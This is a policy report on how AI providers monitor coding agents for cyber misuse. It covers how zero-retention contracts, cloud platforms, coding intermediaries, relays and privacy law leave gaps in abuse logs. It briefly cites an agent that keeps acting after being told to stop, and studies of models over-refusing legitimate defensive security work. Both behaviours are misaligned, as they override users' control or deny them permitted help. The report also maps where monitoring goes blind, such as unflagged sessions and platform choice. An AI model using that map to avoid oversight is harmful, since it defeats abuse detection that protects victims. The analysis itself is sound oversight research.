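# Gaps in monitoring AI models for cyber misuse: zero data retention, privacy law and secrets in customer code

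## What an AI provider can record about cyber use

AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to large language models, which write text and code. Some customers try to use these models to break into networks, write malware or steal data. To find them, providers inspect what customers send and what the models return, and keep some of that traffic for later study. This monitoring has become more urgent as the models have improved. OpenAI wrote in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its models had gone from completing a few lines of code to working alone for hours or even days.

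For some traffic, however, the provider has little or nothing to study afterwards. How much is missing depends on which records exist. This is easiest to see by following one request.

### The path of one request

A developer asks a coding agent why a login page accepts expired passwords. A coding agent is a program in which a model chooses each step and the program uses tools to carry it out, such as by opening a file, running a command or editing code. Anthropic's *Data usage* describes the path a request takes in its agent, Claude Code. The details below are as of May 2026.

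Claude Code runs on the developer's machine. It builds a prompt from the question, the files it has opened and the output of earlier commands. It also saves a plain-text transcript of the session there, for 30 days by default. The prompt and the transcript are both customer content. According to Anthropic's monitoring guide, a company's administrators can also send usage records from Claude Code to their own collection server, so the customer may hold records that the provider lacks.

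The prompt then travels to the provider under TLS, the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic. TLS stops eavesdroppers from reading the prompt in transit, but the provider's systems have to decrypt it before the model can process it. By now the provider also has metadata: the account, the time, the model, the size of the request and the network address. OpenAI's developer documentation of 23 November 2026 classes these records as "system data", along with billing information and support requests. The line between content and metadata is partly a matter of definition. OpenAI also classes the "structured output schema", a template for the form of the answer, as system data, even though the developer writes it and its field names could reveal a lot about the project.

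Classifiers score the text while the request is being processed. AWS (Amazon's cloud business) said in April 2026 that its own classifier assigns a type of harm and a level of confidence. The result is a derived signal, a small record that can be kept after the text is gone. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring log stores such classifier outputs with prompts and responses, by default for up to 30 days.

Some product features also store data, called application state. The Responses API, one of OpenAI's main interfaces, keeps response data for at least 30 days by default. A prompt cache, which stores work the model has already done so that the same text isn't processed twice, lasts at most 24 hours. Application state can contain the same text as the abuse-monitoring log, but its purpose is to make the features work, and a customer who never uses them has no application state stored.

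The model's answer goes back to the developer's machine, often as an instruction to run a command. The agent runs the command and puts the output into the next request, so one task can take dozens of requests. The provider learns what a command did only from that output. Before Claude Code fetches a web page, it also sends Anthropic the site's hostname, but not the full address, to check against a blocklist. Separately, it sends operational statistics that contain no code or file paths.

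A developer can instead run the session on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic then copies the code repository to a virtual machine and routes all outbound traffic through a proxy that logs it. Anthropic would therefore have a network record of an attack launched from the virtual machine, but only the conversation if the same attack were launched from a laptop.

Many companies reach these models through a cloud platform, which changes who holds the records. Microsoft states in documentation from May 2026 that it hosts OpenAI's models in its own environment and does not make prompts available to OpenAI. Requests to Claude on Microsoft's platform, however, were passed on to Anthropic at that time. AWS does not share the traffic it stores with the model's developer, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* (European edition, 4 November 2026).

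### Processing, inspecting, storing and reading

A provider can process customer content, inspect it automatically, store it, or let an employee read it. People often confuse these four actions. Only processing is necessary to produce an answer. Automatic inspection does not require storage, because a classifier can score text as it passes through. In practice, employees can read content only if it is stored, if only briefly. A provider can also store content for months without giving any employee permission to open it.

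Contracts and product settings pull these acts apart in different ways:

| Arrangement | Automated inspection | Storage for abuse monitoring | Reading by staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, default (May 2026) | Yes | Yes, for human review | Flagged content only |
| Microsoft, modified abuse monitoring (May 2026) | May continue | No | No |
| AWS, OpenAI's proprietary models (November 2026) | Yes | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | None announced |
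| AWS, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 (November 2026) | Yes | All traffic, up to 30 days | Possible for flagged traffic |
| OpenAI, Private Retention (November 2026) | Yes | Yes, encrypted | No, unless the law requires it |

OpenAI and AWS both make an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, which they may keep and review.

A customer could easily misread the terms of Microsoft's modified setting. Microsoft stores no prompts or responses for abuse monitoring and no employee reads them, but AI models may still review them as they pass. If that review suggests severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contract setting under which the provider does not store prompts and responses after it has processed a request. OpenAI also keeps automated checks in place under ZDR. *Offering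 Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes these checks as judging each interaction individually.

Providers that let staff read content restrict that access. *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic's rules for its most capable models, in force from 9 June 2026, barred employees from reading stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers could open conversations through a controlled path, for instance after an automated system flagged one, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

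### What the records are for

Blocking requires the least data retention, because the text has to exist only while a classifier scores it. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes stopping responses outright in a narrow set of cases, and more often steering them by adding instructions to the model when a user seems to want spam or malware.

A provider needs some record of an account's past violations to decide whether to ban it. OpenAI considers past and repeat violations when it chooses between a warning, a restriction and termination, according to *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). A list of old classifier scores tied to the account might be enough for that decision, but an appeal is harder to decide. If the customer says the flagged session was an authorised security test, somebody has to check what happened in it. A provider that kept no content must decide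 from the score and whatever the customer chooses to provide.

To link related requests, a provider needs the content of many sessions, or at least a good summary of each. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for signs of misuse at the account level. Its investigators also compare suspicious activity with outside evidence, such as public code repositories and industry reports.

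To warn a victim, a provider needs details that a derived signal does not preserve. The target's name or network address is likely to be in a command, a configuration file or a batch of stolen data. The provider cannot identify the victim from a record that reads "credential theft, high confidence".

Providers also want to know whether a model behaves in use as it did in tests. Anthropic runs safety evaluations before each release, but these cover only the scenarios that somebody thought of. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop. To find out how often that happens, a provider needs transcripts of ordinary work, including sessions that no classifier flagged.

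### Why one request rarely settles the matter

Suppose the developer asks for an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to gain access. An intruder needs that code, and so does a penetration tester, whom a company hires to attack its own systems and report the weak points. Only the tester has a signed agreement with the company, and neither the prompt nor the repository is likely to contain it. OpenAI gives a milder example, in which the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a team that plans to patch its product or from someone looking for a way in.

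In 2026, Anthropic described how the classifiers for its model Claude Fable 5 sort cyber requests into four categories: prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. High-risk dual use includes exploit development and lateral movement (going from one compromised machine to the next). Anthropic thinks legitimate and harmful uses in this category differ in who does the work and under what authorisation. It cannot yet establish either well enough, so it aims to block the whole category until it has better ways to give access only to people it can trust. Anthropic concedes that defenders also regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading security software.

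In *CyberDualEval*, Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026) built 430 tasks from known vulnerabilities and asked ten models to produce an analysis, a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw is real) and a working exploit for each. For one flaw in the programming language PHP, the analysis explains some faulty error handling, the proof of concept crashes PHP, and the exploit gives remote control of a server. Proofs of concept are the hardest to classify, because some are harmless and others are close to working exploits. Three security experts graded each proof of concept on a four-step scale, based on how much work an attacker would still have to do. Pairs of experts gave the same grade in only 52.5% of comparisons, although they agreed on whether the code was safe or risky in 82.4%. They graded only how dangerous the code was and did not have to guess who wanted it.

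Five of the seven closed models (those available only through a provider) refused every proof of concept and every exploit, including 157 proofs of concept that the experts had judged safe. The researchers scored each model by adding the share of safe requests it granted to the share of risky requests it refused, then subtracting one. A crude rule that grants every analysis and refuses everything else would score 0.733. GPT-6 Astra came closest to that score, at 0.724. Of the closed models' refusals, 99.5% came from the provider's content filters or from a switch to another model, rather than from the model itself. In effect, most of these filters sort requests by kind, and the text of a request allows for about that much sorting.

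Stating one's purpose does not help much. On a 50-task subset, Saebo and colleagues added a plausible line of context to the prompt, such as that the user was testing a client's systems. This barely changed the responses of three of the five models. When the user claimed to be working on a lab assignment, Claude Opus 5.5 granted 37.0% of safe requests, down from 53.4%, and GPT-5.6 Terra refused 20.8% of risky ones, down from 54.5%.

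*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 2,390 prompts from a US student competition in which teams defend live systems. Models refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of the rest. Removing the mention lowered the first rate to 13.7%. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the exact rates, because the models date from 2024 and the researchers identified both refusals and authorisation by matching text patterns. Refusing such prompts makes some sense, since anyone can claim to be authorised and attackers do make that claim.

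To distinguish a tester from an intruder, a provider has to look beyond the request to a verified identity, the account's history, or what the same user asked before and after. The alternative is to refuse every doubtful request, but that can drive defenders to models the provider can't monitor. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face found that leading models refused to help with critical defensive work, so it switched to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When a company hosts a model itself, no AI provider has a record of the work done on it.

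### Coverage gaps

A coverage gap is traffic in which a given kind of misuse could not be detected or investigated with existing records. The same traffic can therefore be covered for one purpose but not for another. Suppose a provider scans every request from a customer but stores nothing. If an employee of that customer asks for ransomware, a real-time classifier can block the request, so there is no gap for that purpose. If the employee gets past the classifier and an investigator asks a month later which hospital was the target, the provider has no records to search.

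Even when a provider stores content, its staff may not be able to review all of it. Microsoft's reviewers may open only content that its monitoring system has flagged or linked to a suspicious pattern, so they never see an attack that the system misses. Under OpenAI's Private Retention, software can look for patterns in stored traffic, but no employee can open a conversation to check whether an authorized test set off an alert.

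Gaps in what a provider can record come from contracts, law and the sensitivity of the content. A customer may negotiate terms such as zero data retention (ZDR) that keep its content out of the provider's logs. Privacy statutes and data-location rules limit what a provider may keep, for how long and in which country. Developer traffic also contains passwords, access keys and unpublished code, which make any stored copy worth stealing and give both the provider and the customer a reason not to keep one. These causes can overlap. As of 23 November 2026, a customer who wanted OpenAI to store its content in Japan first had to have either ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring, a setting that keeps customer content out of the abuse-monitoring log. Choosing to store data in Japan therefore also left the people looking for misuse without that customer's prompts.

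## What zero-retention contracts remove and what they leave

Zero data retention (ZDR) and Modified Abuse Monitoring (MAM) are exceptions that customers have to apply for. OpenAI must approve each applicant and attaches further requirements, according to its developer documentation of 23 November 2026, which is also the source of the terms below. An approved customer can choose ZDR, MAM or neither for each project. One company may therefore have a research team whose prompts OpenAI keeps for 30 days and a product team whose prompts it never logs.

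### OpenAI's two settings

Both settings keep customer content out of the abuse-monitoring log on every endpoint. (An endpoint is an address at which OpenAI offers one function, such as generating text or storing a file.) MAM leaves application state in place, so the Responses API still saves a MAM customer's responses by default. On the main text endpoints, developers normally use a parameter called "store" to decide whether to save a response. For a ZDR customer, OpenAI treats this parameter as false even if the request sets it to true, so a programmer can't switch storage on by mistake.

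OpenAI's endpoints for files, batches of requests, saved conversations, hosted agents and fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples) are not eligible for ZDR. OpenAI may store application state from them even when a customer has ZDR turned on, and most of that data stays until the customer deletes it. Suppose an intruder uses a ZDR customer's account to upload a stolen database and asks the model to pick out the passwords. The file may stay on OpenAI's servers for months, but the abuse-monitoring log never contains the prompt or the answer. So the amount of data a provider stores is a poor guide to how much its investigators can use.

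Some copies are deleted too soon for an investigator who starts work a week later to find them. The prompt cache, which holds encrypted numbers that the model computed from the prompt, is deleted within a day. A response that the model generates in the background stays on disk for about ten minutes so that the customer's program can collect it.

Both settings have an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse, but neither has one for a prompt that looks like an attempt to write ransomware. OpenAI can tell a customer in writing that a given model is no longer eligible for ZDR, but it must give notice first, so it can't recover the earlier prompts that raised the suspicion.

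MAM and ZDR exclude only customer content from the abuse-monitoring log. OpenAI classes classifier outputs as metadata, so the wording allows it to keep these derived signals. Its August 2026 announcement supports this reading, since it says the new monitoring system would send OpenAI a narrow signal naming the type of activity, much as its existing systems do. OpenAI gives no separate retention period for signals from ZDR traffic. System data, such as account and billing records, also remains.

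Customers who enable either setting become responsible for making sure their users follow OpenAI's policies and for meeting any legal duties to moderate or report content. This makes sense, since the customer can see things that OpenAI no longer can. But a company that chose ZDR because it didn't want its prompts stored anywhere may keep no log of its own, and then nobody can reconstruct what a user did.

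### Anthropic's ordinary terms

Anthropic's usual zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement does not cover its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, unless Anthropic expressly authorises it. As of 4 December 2026, Anthropic's *API and data retention* calls this arrangement "Legacy ZDR" to distinguish it from a newer one in which the customer holds the monitoring records. Customers request Legacy ZDR from the sales team. Anthropic enables it separately for each organisation, so a customer that opens a second organisation under the same account has to ask again.

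Anthropic's documents are unclear about how long the company keeps data from customers without ZDR. According to *How long do you store my organization's data?*, as of June 2026, Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. According to the December documentation, it does not retain conversation content by default, except for Covered Models. That documentation also refers readers to the commercial retention policy for standard terms, so the 30-day limit probably still applies.

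Anthropic's ZDR terms differ most from OpenAI's in how they treat flagged content. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, it may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under ZDR. Suppose an employee of a ZDR customer asks for ransomware and a classifier catches the request. OpenAI would have a record of only the account and a category of harm, while Anthropic could have the whole session. But the classifier has to flag the session before the text is deleted, so the terms preserve evidence only of misuse that the classifiers already recognise. If the requests look like routine network administration and go unflagged, and a victim comes forward three weeks later, Anthropic has no more to search than OpenAI does.

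Anthropic also retains "User Safety classifier results" under ZDR to enforce its usage policy. It confirmed this in September 2026 but didn't say how long it keeps them. Its general commercial terms of June 2026 set a limit of seven years for the scores of flagged chats. An older document, Anthropic's *Data input controls and audit* (as of May 2024), gave seven years for scores across all products. Seven years is thus a fair guess for a flagged session under ZDR, but the period for an unflagged one is unknown. If Anthropic keeps both text and scores for the maximum periods, it will hold a score for five years after deleting the text, and during those years nobody could check whether the classifier had been right.

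Anthropic's ZDR agreement, like OpenAI's, leaves out many features. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days, data from its code-execution containers for up to 30 days, and uploaded files until they expire or somebody deletes them. Its API generally doesn't block ZDR customers from using these features, though customers under its terms for US health data get an error. A routine update can also take a developer outside ZDR. Versions of Anthropic's web search tool from 9 February 2026 onwards filter results by running code, so ZDR doesn't cover them unless the developer turns the filtering off.

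For Claude Code, zero data retention depends on how the developer logs in. Anthropic warned in November 2026 that it does not cover sessions under a personal account or a key from another organisation. Administrators can force developers to log in through the right organisation. Otherwise, a company may believe that Anthropic stores none of its code while some of its staff work in sessions that are stored.

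ZDR can also reduce what the customer itself can look up. Anthropic's Compliance API gives companies access to records of their staff's activity. It stores transcripts for six years by default when employees run Claude Code on their machines, but it does not capture these sessions under ZDR. Unless the company collects its own records, the fullest account of a session is then the plain-text transcript on the developer's machine, which a developer under suspicion could alter or delete.

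### Who holds the records on a cloud platform

On a cloud platform, the company that looks for abuse may not be the company that built the model, and the platform's name isn't enough to tell which one it is. As of December 2026, Anthropic was the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf, for Claude Platform on AWS. AWS was the processor for Amazon Bedrock, its marketplace for models. Two companies that both use Claude on AWS could therefore have their records with different firms. Google Cloud also offered Claude in two versions, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google.

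**Amazon Bedrock.** AWS's *Data retention*, as of 23 November 2026, describes a scale of settings. At one end, "none" means AWS writes no request or response to lasting storage. The "default" setting applies the model's own policy, and "aws_review" allows AWS to keep content and let its staff review it. Each model has a minimum setting, and Bedrock refuses the request if the customer's setting is lower. Customers choose a setting separately for each region, so selecting "none" in one region does not apply it to the others.

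For models that permit "none", such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps no content, regardless of which retention setting the customer selects. AWS states that retention has not changed for any Claude model released before Claude Fable 5. Customers of those models get the effect of ZDR without applying for it or being vetted. The traffic doesn't reach Anthropic either. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that data from all earlier models had stayed inside AWS, so Anthropic's investigators would not see these sessions at all.

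Developers of models on Bedrock may have received some derived signals. On 3 June 2026, AWS stated that it might compile classifier metrics and share them with model providers, but would never share the content. In the European edition of 4 November, AWS says only that it does not share the inputs and outputs it retains, so it is unclear whether it shares metrics.

To use Fable 5 at its launch in June, AWS customers had to accept a setting that let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which demanded 30 days of retention and human review. By 23 November, AWS described that setting as "legacy" and said it did not share content with model providers. AWS employees now carry out the review that Anthropic requires. In the same description, AWS doesn't explain what, if anything, those employees report back to Anthropic.

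As of 23 November 2026, Google's Agent Platform has separate rules for three groups of models. For most of its own models, Google logs prompts only if a classifier flags them as suspicious. It may keep them for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read them. This logging applies only to customers on Google's standard online terms, and customers with a separate contract, the Google Cloud Master Agreement, are exempt by default.

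The second group, "Advanced AI", consists of models from other companies, including all versions of Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and OpenAI's Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna models. Google keeps logs of every prompt and response for these models for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's developer run automated tools on the logs. Authorised Google employees may assess flagged prompts. Some developers offer ZDR for particular models, but the customer needs the developer's approval.

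Claude Opus 4.7 and later versions belong to this group only when a customer uses them under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, a scheme for approved cybersecurity work. Google stated in August 2026 that prompt logging was off by default for partner models in general. Google therefore records approved security teams but not, by default, anonymous users of the same models. This is defensible if approved users get more dangerous help, but the logs contain little about people who avoid the programme.

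The third group contains only a "Cyber Permissive" version of Gemini 4 Argon. Google may log its prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own environment. Software splits them into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping pieces of text used to compare documents, and analyses patterns of use. If the customer has a Master Agreement, no Google employee may review the logs, and Google describes this arrangement as meeting ZDR standards. Customers comparing offers therefore can't assume that "ZDR" means their prompts aren't stored.

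Google and Anthropic also give different accounts of where Fable 5 data goes. Google says customers must enable data sharing with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Anthropic said in July and December 2026 that retained data stays in Google's environment. Both statements could be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the logs within Google's systems, but neither company explicitly says that they do.

A customer who is exempt from abuse logging can still leave data with Google. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, as of 30 October 2026, lists the features to avoid for zero retention. If a model uses Google Search to support its answers, Google keeps the resulting queries for up to three days, and the customer can't prevent it. Those queries are not linked to any customer, so they would be little help in tracing an attacker. CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and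 fixing flaws in code, stores snippets of source code for up to seven days while a scan is in progress and clears them within seconds of a session ending.

**Microsoft Foundry.** Microsoft alone holds the records for OpenAI's models on its platform. When its software detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's traffic for review. Microsoft explained in May 2026 that it separates the content stored for human review by the ID of the customer's Foundry resource. Even under the modified setting, Microsoft can restrict a customer for recurring abuse. That requires some record of earlier detections, but Microsoft doesn't describe one. In July 2025, Microsoft warned that detection "may be less accurate" without human review, but didn't say by how much.

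Claude works differently on the same platform. Customers can have it hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, or by Anthropic, but Anthropic "operates the inference and is the data processor", according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reported in June that zero data retention (ZDR) was available for sensitive work. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that, even with Azure hosting, automatic safeguards can flag content for review by Anthropic's Trust and Safety team. If an attacker uses an OpenAI model in Foundry to find a flaw and Claude to write the exploit, Microsoft and Anthropic each hold only part of the evidence, assuming both kept any.

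These differences also let customers choose how much of their traffic is logged. In November 2026, a company that used GPT-5.6 Sol through Google had all its traffic logged unless it obtained an exemption. AWS stored only flagged traffic for OpenAI's proprietary models. A company that bought the model directly from OpenAI had everything logged by default and nothing logged under ZDR. Most companies will choose a platform for other reasons, but someone planning an attack could choose one based on these terms.

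### Coding products and other intermediaries

Many developers use AI models only through a coding product such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot, which collects the relevant code, adds its own instructions and sends the prompt to a model. The model provider's customer is usually the company that makes the product rather than the developer.

If such a product has a privacy mode, the mode has to cover both the records kept by the product's company and those kept by the model provider. The company controls what it stores on its own servers, but it can promise that the model provider stores nothing only if it has a ZDR agreement with that provider, and the promise has the same exceptions as the agreement. An employer that buys the coding product may never have seen those exceptions, one of which allows Anthropic to keep a flagged session for two years.

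*Covered Models*, as of 24 November 2026, states that certain products built on Claude may offer their own eligible business customers ZDR for Anthropic's Fable models, on terms agreed with the company. Its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to all of this traffic.

The terms can also depend on which model a user chooses within a product. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to contracts, reported in September that AWS's terms for its coding tool Kiro now disclosed that content is retained and may be reviewed by humans when a user selects certain models. A developer could accept this by picking a different model from a menu. Anthropic explained in July 2026 that Claude Code follows the retention setting of the workspace or cloud account it runs through, so the same tool on the same laptop can leave different records depending on the account.

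A provider that can't tell a customer's developers apart may miss an attack by one of them. Suppose the customer runs a coding product with 50,000 developers, each of whom makes 100 requests a day, and one of them spends a day trying to break into a hospital. The provider receives five million requests from the customer that day, of which 100 belong to the attack, and a classifier may flag ten. The provider can't tell whether those ten came from ten people with one odd question each or from one person with ten, which would be much more worrying. Ten flags in five million requests is also too low a rate to make the customer as a whole look suspicious.

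Under ZDR the provider can't go back to the prompts to resolve this, unless it has kept the flagged ones. It also can't easily punish the right person. It could suspend the product's account, but that would cut off the other 49,999 developers, so in practice it has to ask the product's company to find the user. AWS emails questions about suspected abuse to the address on the AWS account. If that account belongs to an intermediary, the intermediary has to respond or AWS may suspend its access. An attacker who moves to another coding product appears under a different customer, and the provider has little information to link the activity on the two products.

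**Identifiers.** An intermediary can restore part of the link by sending a code for each user with every request. The code, which might be a scrambled username, lets the provider group one person's requests without learning who the person is. In the example above, the provider would immediately notice ten flags with the same code.

Anthropic's API has a feature that could serve a similar purpose. Customers can create "user profiles", which Anthropic describes as metadata about the customer's own end customers. The profiles contain no prompts or outputs, and Anthropic keeps them until the customer deletes them, even if the customer has ZDR. A customer could therefore give Anthropic information about its users without having their code stored, though the retention terms do not require it to do so.

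There is little public evidence of what intermediaries send. One intermediary, LLM Gateway, routes requests to many models. Its listing *Azure Anthropic Provider* marks the "safety identifier" as "forwarded" for Claude on Microsoft Foundry and gives the retention period as zero days. This combination is useful for monitoring because the provider can connect a user's requests without the gateway or the provider having to store them. But the listing doesn't establish whether the identifier stands for one person or for a whole company that uses the gateway. It is also the gateway's own description, and it covers one route to one developer's models.

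**Relays.** Some intermediaries, such as third-party relays, have no interest in helping a provider identify anyone. People use relays for lower prices, more convenient payment or models unavailable in their region. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. A relay decrypts each request, so its operator can read or change the request and decide where to send it. Users usually can't see what the relay forwards.

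Wu and colleagues put the same knowledge questions to the relays and to the official services, and flagged relays whose answers differed enough from the official ones. In the first round, they flagged seven of the ten cheaper relays and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. They retested 35 combinations of relay and model after 11 to 18 days, and seven had gained or lost a flag. A flag doesn't prove that the relay had substituted another model, because altered instructions or saved answers could have the same effect. If a relay does substitute a model, the provider the user thinks they are using has no record of the request. The relay may have one, but the researchers did not test whether relays store conversations. They also excluded services that accept only cryptocurrency, which someone hiding an attack might prefer.

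### The arrangements compared

The table leaves out the exception for images of child abuse and content that product features store. "Not stated" means the provider's retention terms do not settle the point.

| Arrangement | Content stored for abuse monitoring | Derived signals stored | Human review | End-user identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default (November 2026) | All, up to 30 days | Yes | Possible | Customer's account, plus users who log in directly |
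| OpenAI, MAM or ZDR (November 2026) | None | Permitted, no period given | No | Same as default |
| Anthropic, ordinary ZDR (December 2026) | Flagged sessions, up to 2 years | Yes, no period given | Not stated | Customer's account, plus optional user profiles |
| AWS, Claude models before Fable 5 (November 2026) | None | Classifier metrics, as of June 2026 | No | AWS account |
| Google, most of its own models, online terms (November 2026) | Suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | Not stated | Yes, if flagged | Google Cloud customer |
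| Google, most of its own models, Master Agreement (November 2026) | None by default | Not stated | No | Google Cloud customer |
| Google, "Advanced AI" (November 2026) | All, up to 30 days | Not stated | Yes, if flagged | Google Cloud customer |
| Microsoft, modified abuse monitoring (May 2026) | None | Implied but not described | No | Foundry resource |
| Coding product with its own ZDR agreement | Depends on the provider's ZDR terms | Depends on the provider's ZDR terms | Depends on the provider's ZDR terms | The product's account, unless it forwards an identifier |

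OpenAI didn't give the share of its traffic under ZDR when it wrote about the programme in August 2026, and the retention terms of Anthropic, AWS, Google and Microsoft contain no such figure either. So an outsider can't tell whether zero-retention contracts cover 2% of requests or half of them.

A useful figure would give the share of requests for which no content remains, separately for each model and each route by which customers reach it. The number of ZDR contracts would not show this, because one contract with a popular coding product could cover more requests than a thousand contracts with small firms. The count would also miss customers who never signed a ZDR agreement but whose prompts nobody stores for abuse monitoring, such as users of older Claude models on Bedrock and many of Google's Master Agreement customers.

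## How privacy law and data-location rules limit logging

Many customers want zero data retention (ZDR) because of the rules they work under. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found its most capable models difficult to use when the company made 30 days of retention a condition of using them in 2026. Europe's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), governs who may decide to keep prompts, for what purpose and for how long, but it does not forbid a provider to keep them for 30 days. Contracts, promises about where data is stored, and secrecy rules for particular kinds of information set firmer limits.

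### What the GDPR asks of an abuse log

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers any information about an identifiable person. An abuse-monitoring log contains a lot of this information because it ties prompts to an account, and the prompts may include names from a customer database or an email that a developer pasted in. If an intruder asks a model to sort a stolen list of patients, the log also contains those patients' information. The regulation also covers derived signals that can be traced to a person, such as a "likely credential theft" score attached to one developer's account.

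The GDPR gives most of the duties to the "controller", who decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" must follow the controller's instructions. *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of Europe's privacy regulators, describes these roles as crucial to applying the law. OpenAI is a processor for its business customers. ITPro's *OpenAI’s Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* reported that OpenAI planned to make its Irish subsidiary the controller for people in Europe who use ChatGPT on their own account.

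Abuse monitoring doesn't fit the processor's role well. The customer wants answers to its prompts, while the provider wants to know whether somebody is writing ransomware, mainly to protect other people and itself. The EDPB warns that a processor that starts to set its own purposes becomes a controller for that processing and may face sanctions. National Law Review's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines*, which summarises the 2020 draft, lists the length of processing among the "essential" decisions that belong to the controller. A company can't avoid the problem by calling itself a processor in the contract. According to German guidance summarised in Fox Rothschild's *EDPB Controller-Processor Guidelines*, the contract has to match what actually happens, and one company can be a processor for some work and a controller for other work.

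OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024) listed "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among the tasks OpenAI performed for the customer, so customers who signed it had in effect asked to be monitored. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, doesn't mention abuse monitoring. It allows OpenAI to process personal data only to deliver its services under the wider agreement, so any instruction to look for abuse has to come from that agreement. If OpenAI were instead the controller of its abuse log, it could set the purpose itself, but it would need its own legal basis and would owe duties directly to the people whose data the log contains.

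The newer addendum also treats a customer's settings as instructions, so a customer who turns on ZDR has instructed OpenAI not to keep its prompts. If OpenAI kept them anyway to investigate suspected misuse, it would break the contract unless the law required it to keep them. It might also become a controller with no legal basis for processing them. The GDPR does not require ZDR, but it helps to enforce ZDR once a customer has chosen it.

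The most likely legal basis for an abuse log under the GDPR is "legitimate interests". A controller may process personal data if this is necessary for its own or someone else's interests, and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh them. Recital 49 recognises network and information security as such an interest, as long as the processing is "strictly necessary and proportionate". Its examples include preventing unauthorised access and stopping the spread of malicious code. Recitals are not binding in themselves, as ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals* points out, but they guide how courts interpret the law.

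It is less clear how far recital 49 helps an AI provider. It plainly covers a search for stolen API keys, since these threaten the provider's own service. But a customer who uses a model to break into a hospital is attacking someone else's network. The recital also mentions computer emergency response teams and makers of security products, which protect other people's networks, so it arguably covers the hospital too. Even if it doesn't, the GDPR allows a controller to rely on the interests of third parties, such as the hospital.

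The provider still has to weigh these interests against those of the people whose data is in the log. Legal Guide's *Basis for Use* summarises older advice from European regulators, who would consider the public interest, what people reasonably expect, and safeguards such as collecting less data. A provider that announces its monitoring and restricts access to the log does fairly well on this test. The regulators also suggested an unconditional right to opt out, which would defeat the purpose of monitoring because attackers would opt out.

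Under the principle of purpose limitation, a provider can't collect data for one purpose and then use it for an incompatible one. For example, a provider that keeps prompts to catch criminals may later want to use them to study how often its agents ignore an order to stop. These are different purposes, so it would be safer to declare both at the start.

Data minimisation requires a provider to keep no more data than it needs. Anthropic argues that sophisticated misuse can be spread over many tasks, sessions and accounts, so it isn't enough to check each interaction separately and then discard it. If that's right, a provider has good reason to store traffic that no classifier flagged, because each piece of an attack may look harmless. A provider that stores everything but only examines flagged sessions has a much weaker case, since it could do the same work with the flagged sessions alone.

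The European Union's GDPR also limits how long data may be kept, but it doesn't set a number of days. It requires a controller to tell people the storage period, or at least how it decides the period. OpenAI's 30 days and Anthropic's two years for flagged sessions could therefore both be lawful, if each company can justify its choice. Anthropic may also keep the scores it assigned to flagged chats for years after deleting the text, which is probably the hardest practice to defend.

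European regulators count remote access as a transfer, so an investigator in San Francisco who opens a log stored in Dublin has transferred data abroad. The GDPR allows such transfers if the European Commission has judged the other country's protection adequate, or if the companies sign standard clauses that the Commission has approved. OpenAI's addendum provides for both routes. Companies can therefore analyze logs across borders, but with some legal risk, because the EU's highest court struck down earlier arrangements for transfers to the United States in 2015 and 2020.

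Where California's privacy act applies, OpenAI's addendum bars the company from combining one customer's personal data with other customers' data unless the act permits it. Without an exception, this would prevent OpenAI from linking an attacker's activity across several accounts. But California's regulations let service providers use personal data to investigate security incidents and illegal activity, which probably covers most of an abuse team's work.

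### How choosing a region can empty the log

Data residency is a commitment to store, and sometimes process, customer content in a chosen region. As of November 2026, OpenAI requires customers who want any region outside the United States to first get approval for abuse-monitoring controls and sign a "Modified Retention amendment". In most regions, including Japan, the only controls that qualify are zero data retention (ZDR) and Modified Abuse Monitoring (MAM), both of which keep the customer's prompts out of the abuse-monitoring log.

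| Region | Model runs in the region | Control required | Customer content in the abuse-monitoring log |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | None | Yes, by default |
| Europe (EEA and Switzerland) | Yes | ZDR, MAM, Private Retention or Safety Retention | Depends on the control |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, for some models | ZDR or MAM, plus separate approval | No |
| Australia, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom | Not promised | ZDR or MAM | No |

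The table leaves out the exception for images that may show child sexual abuse.

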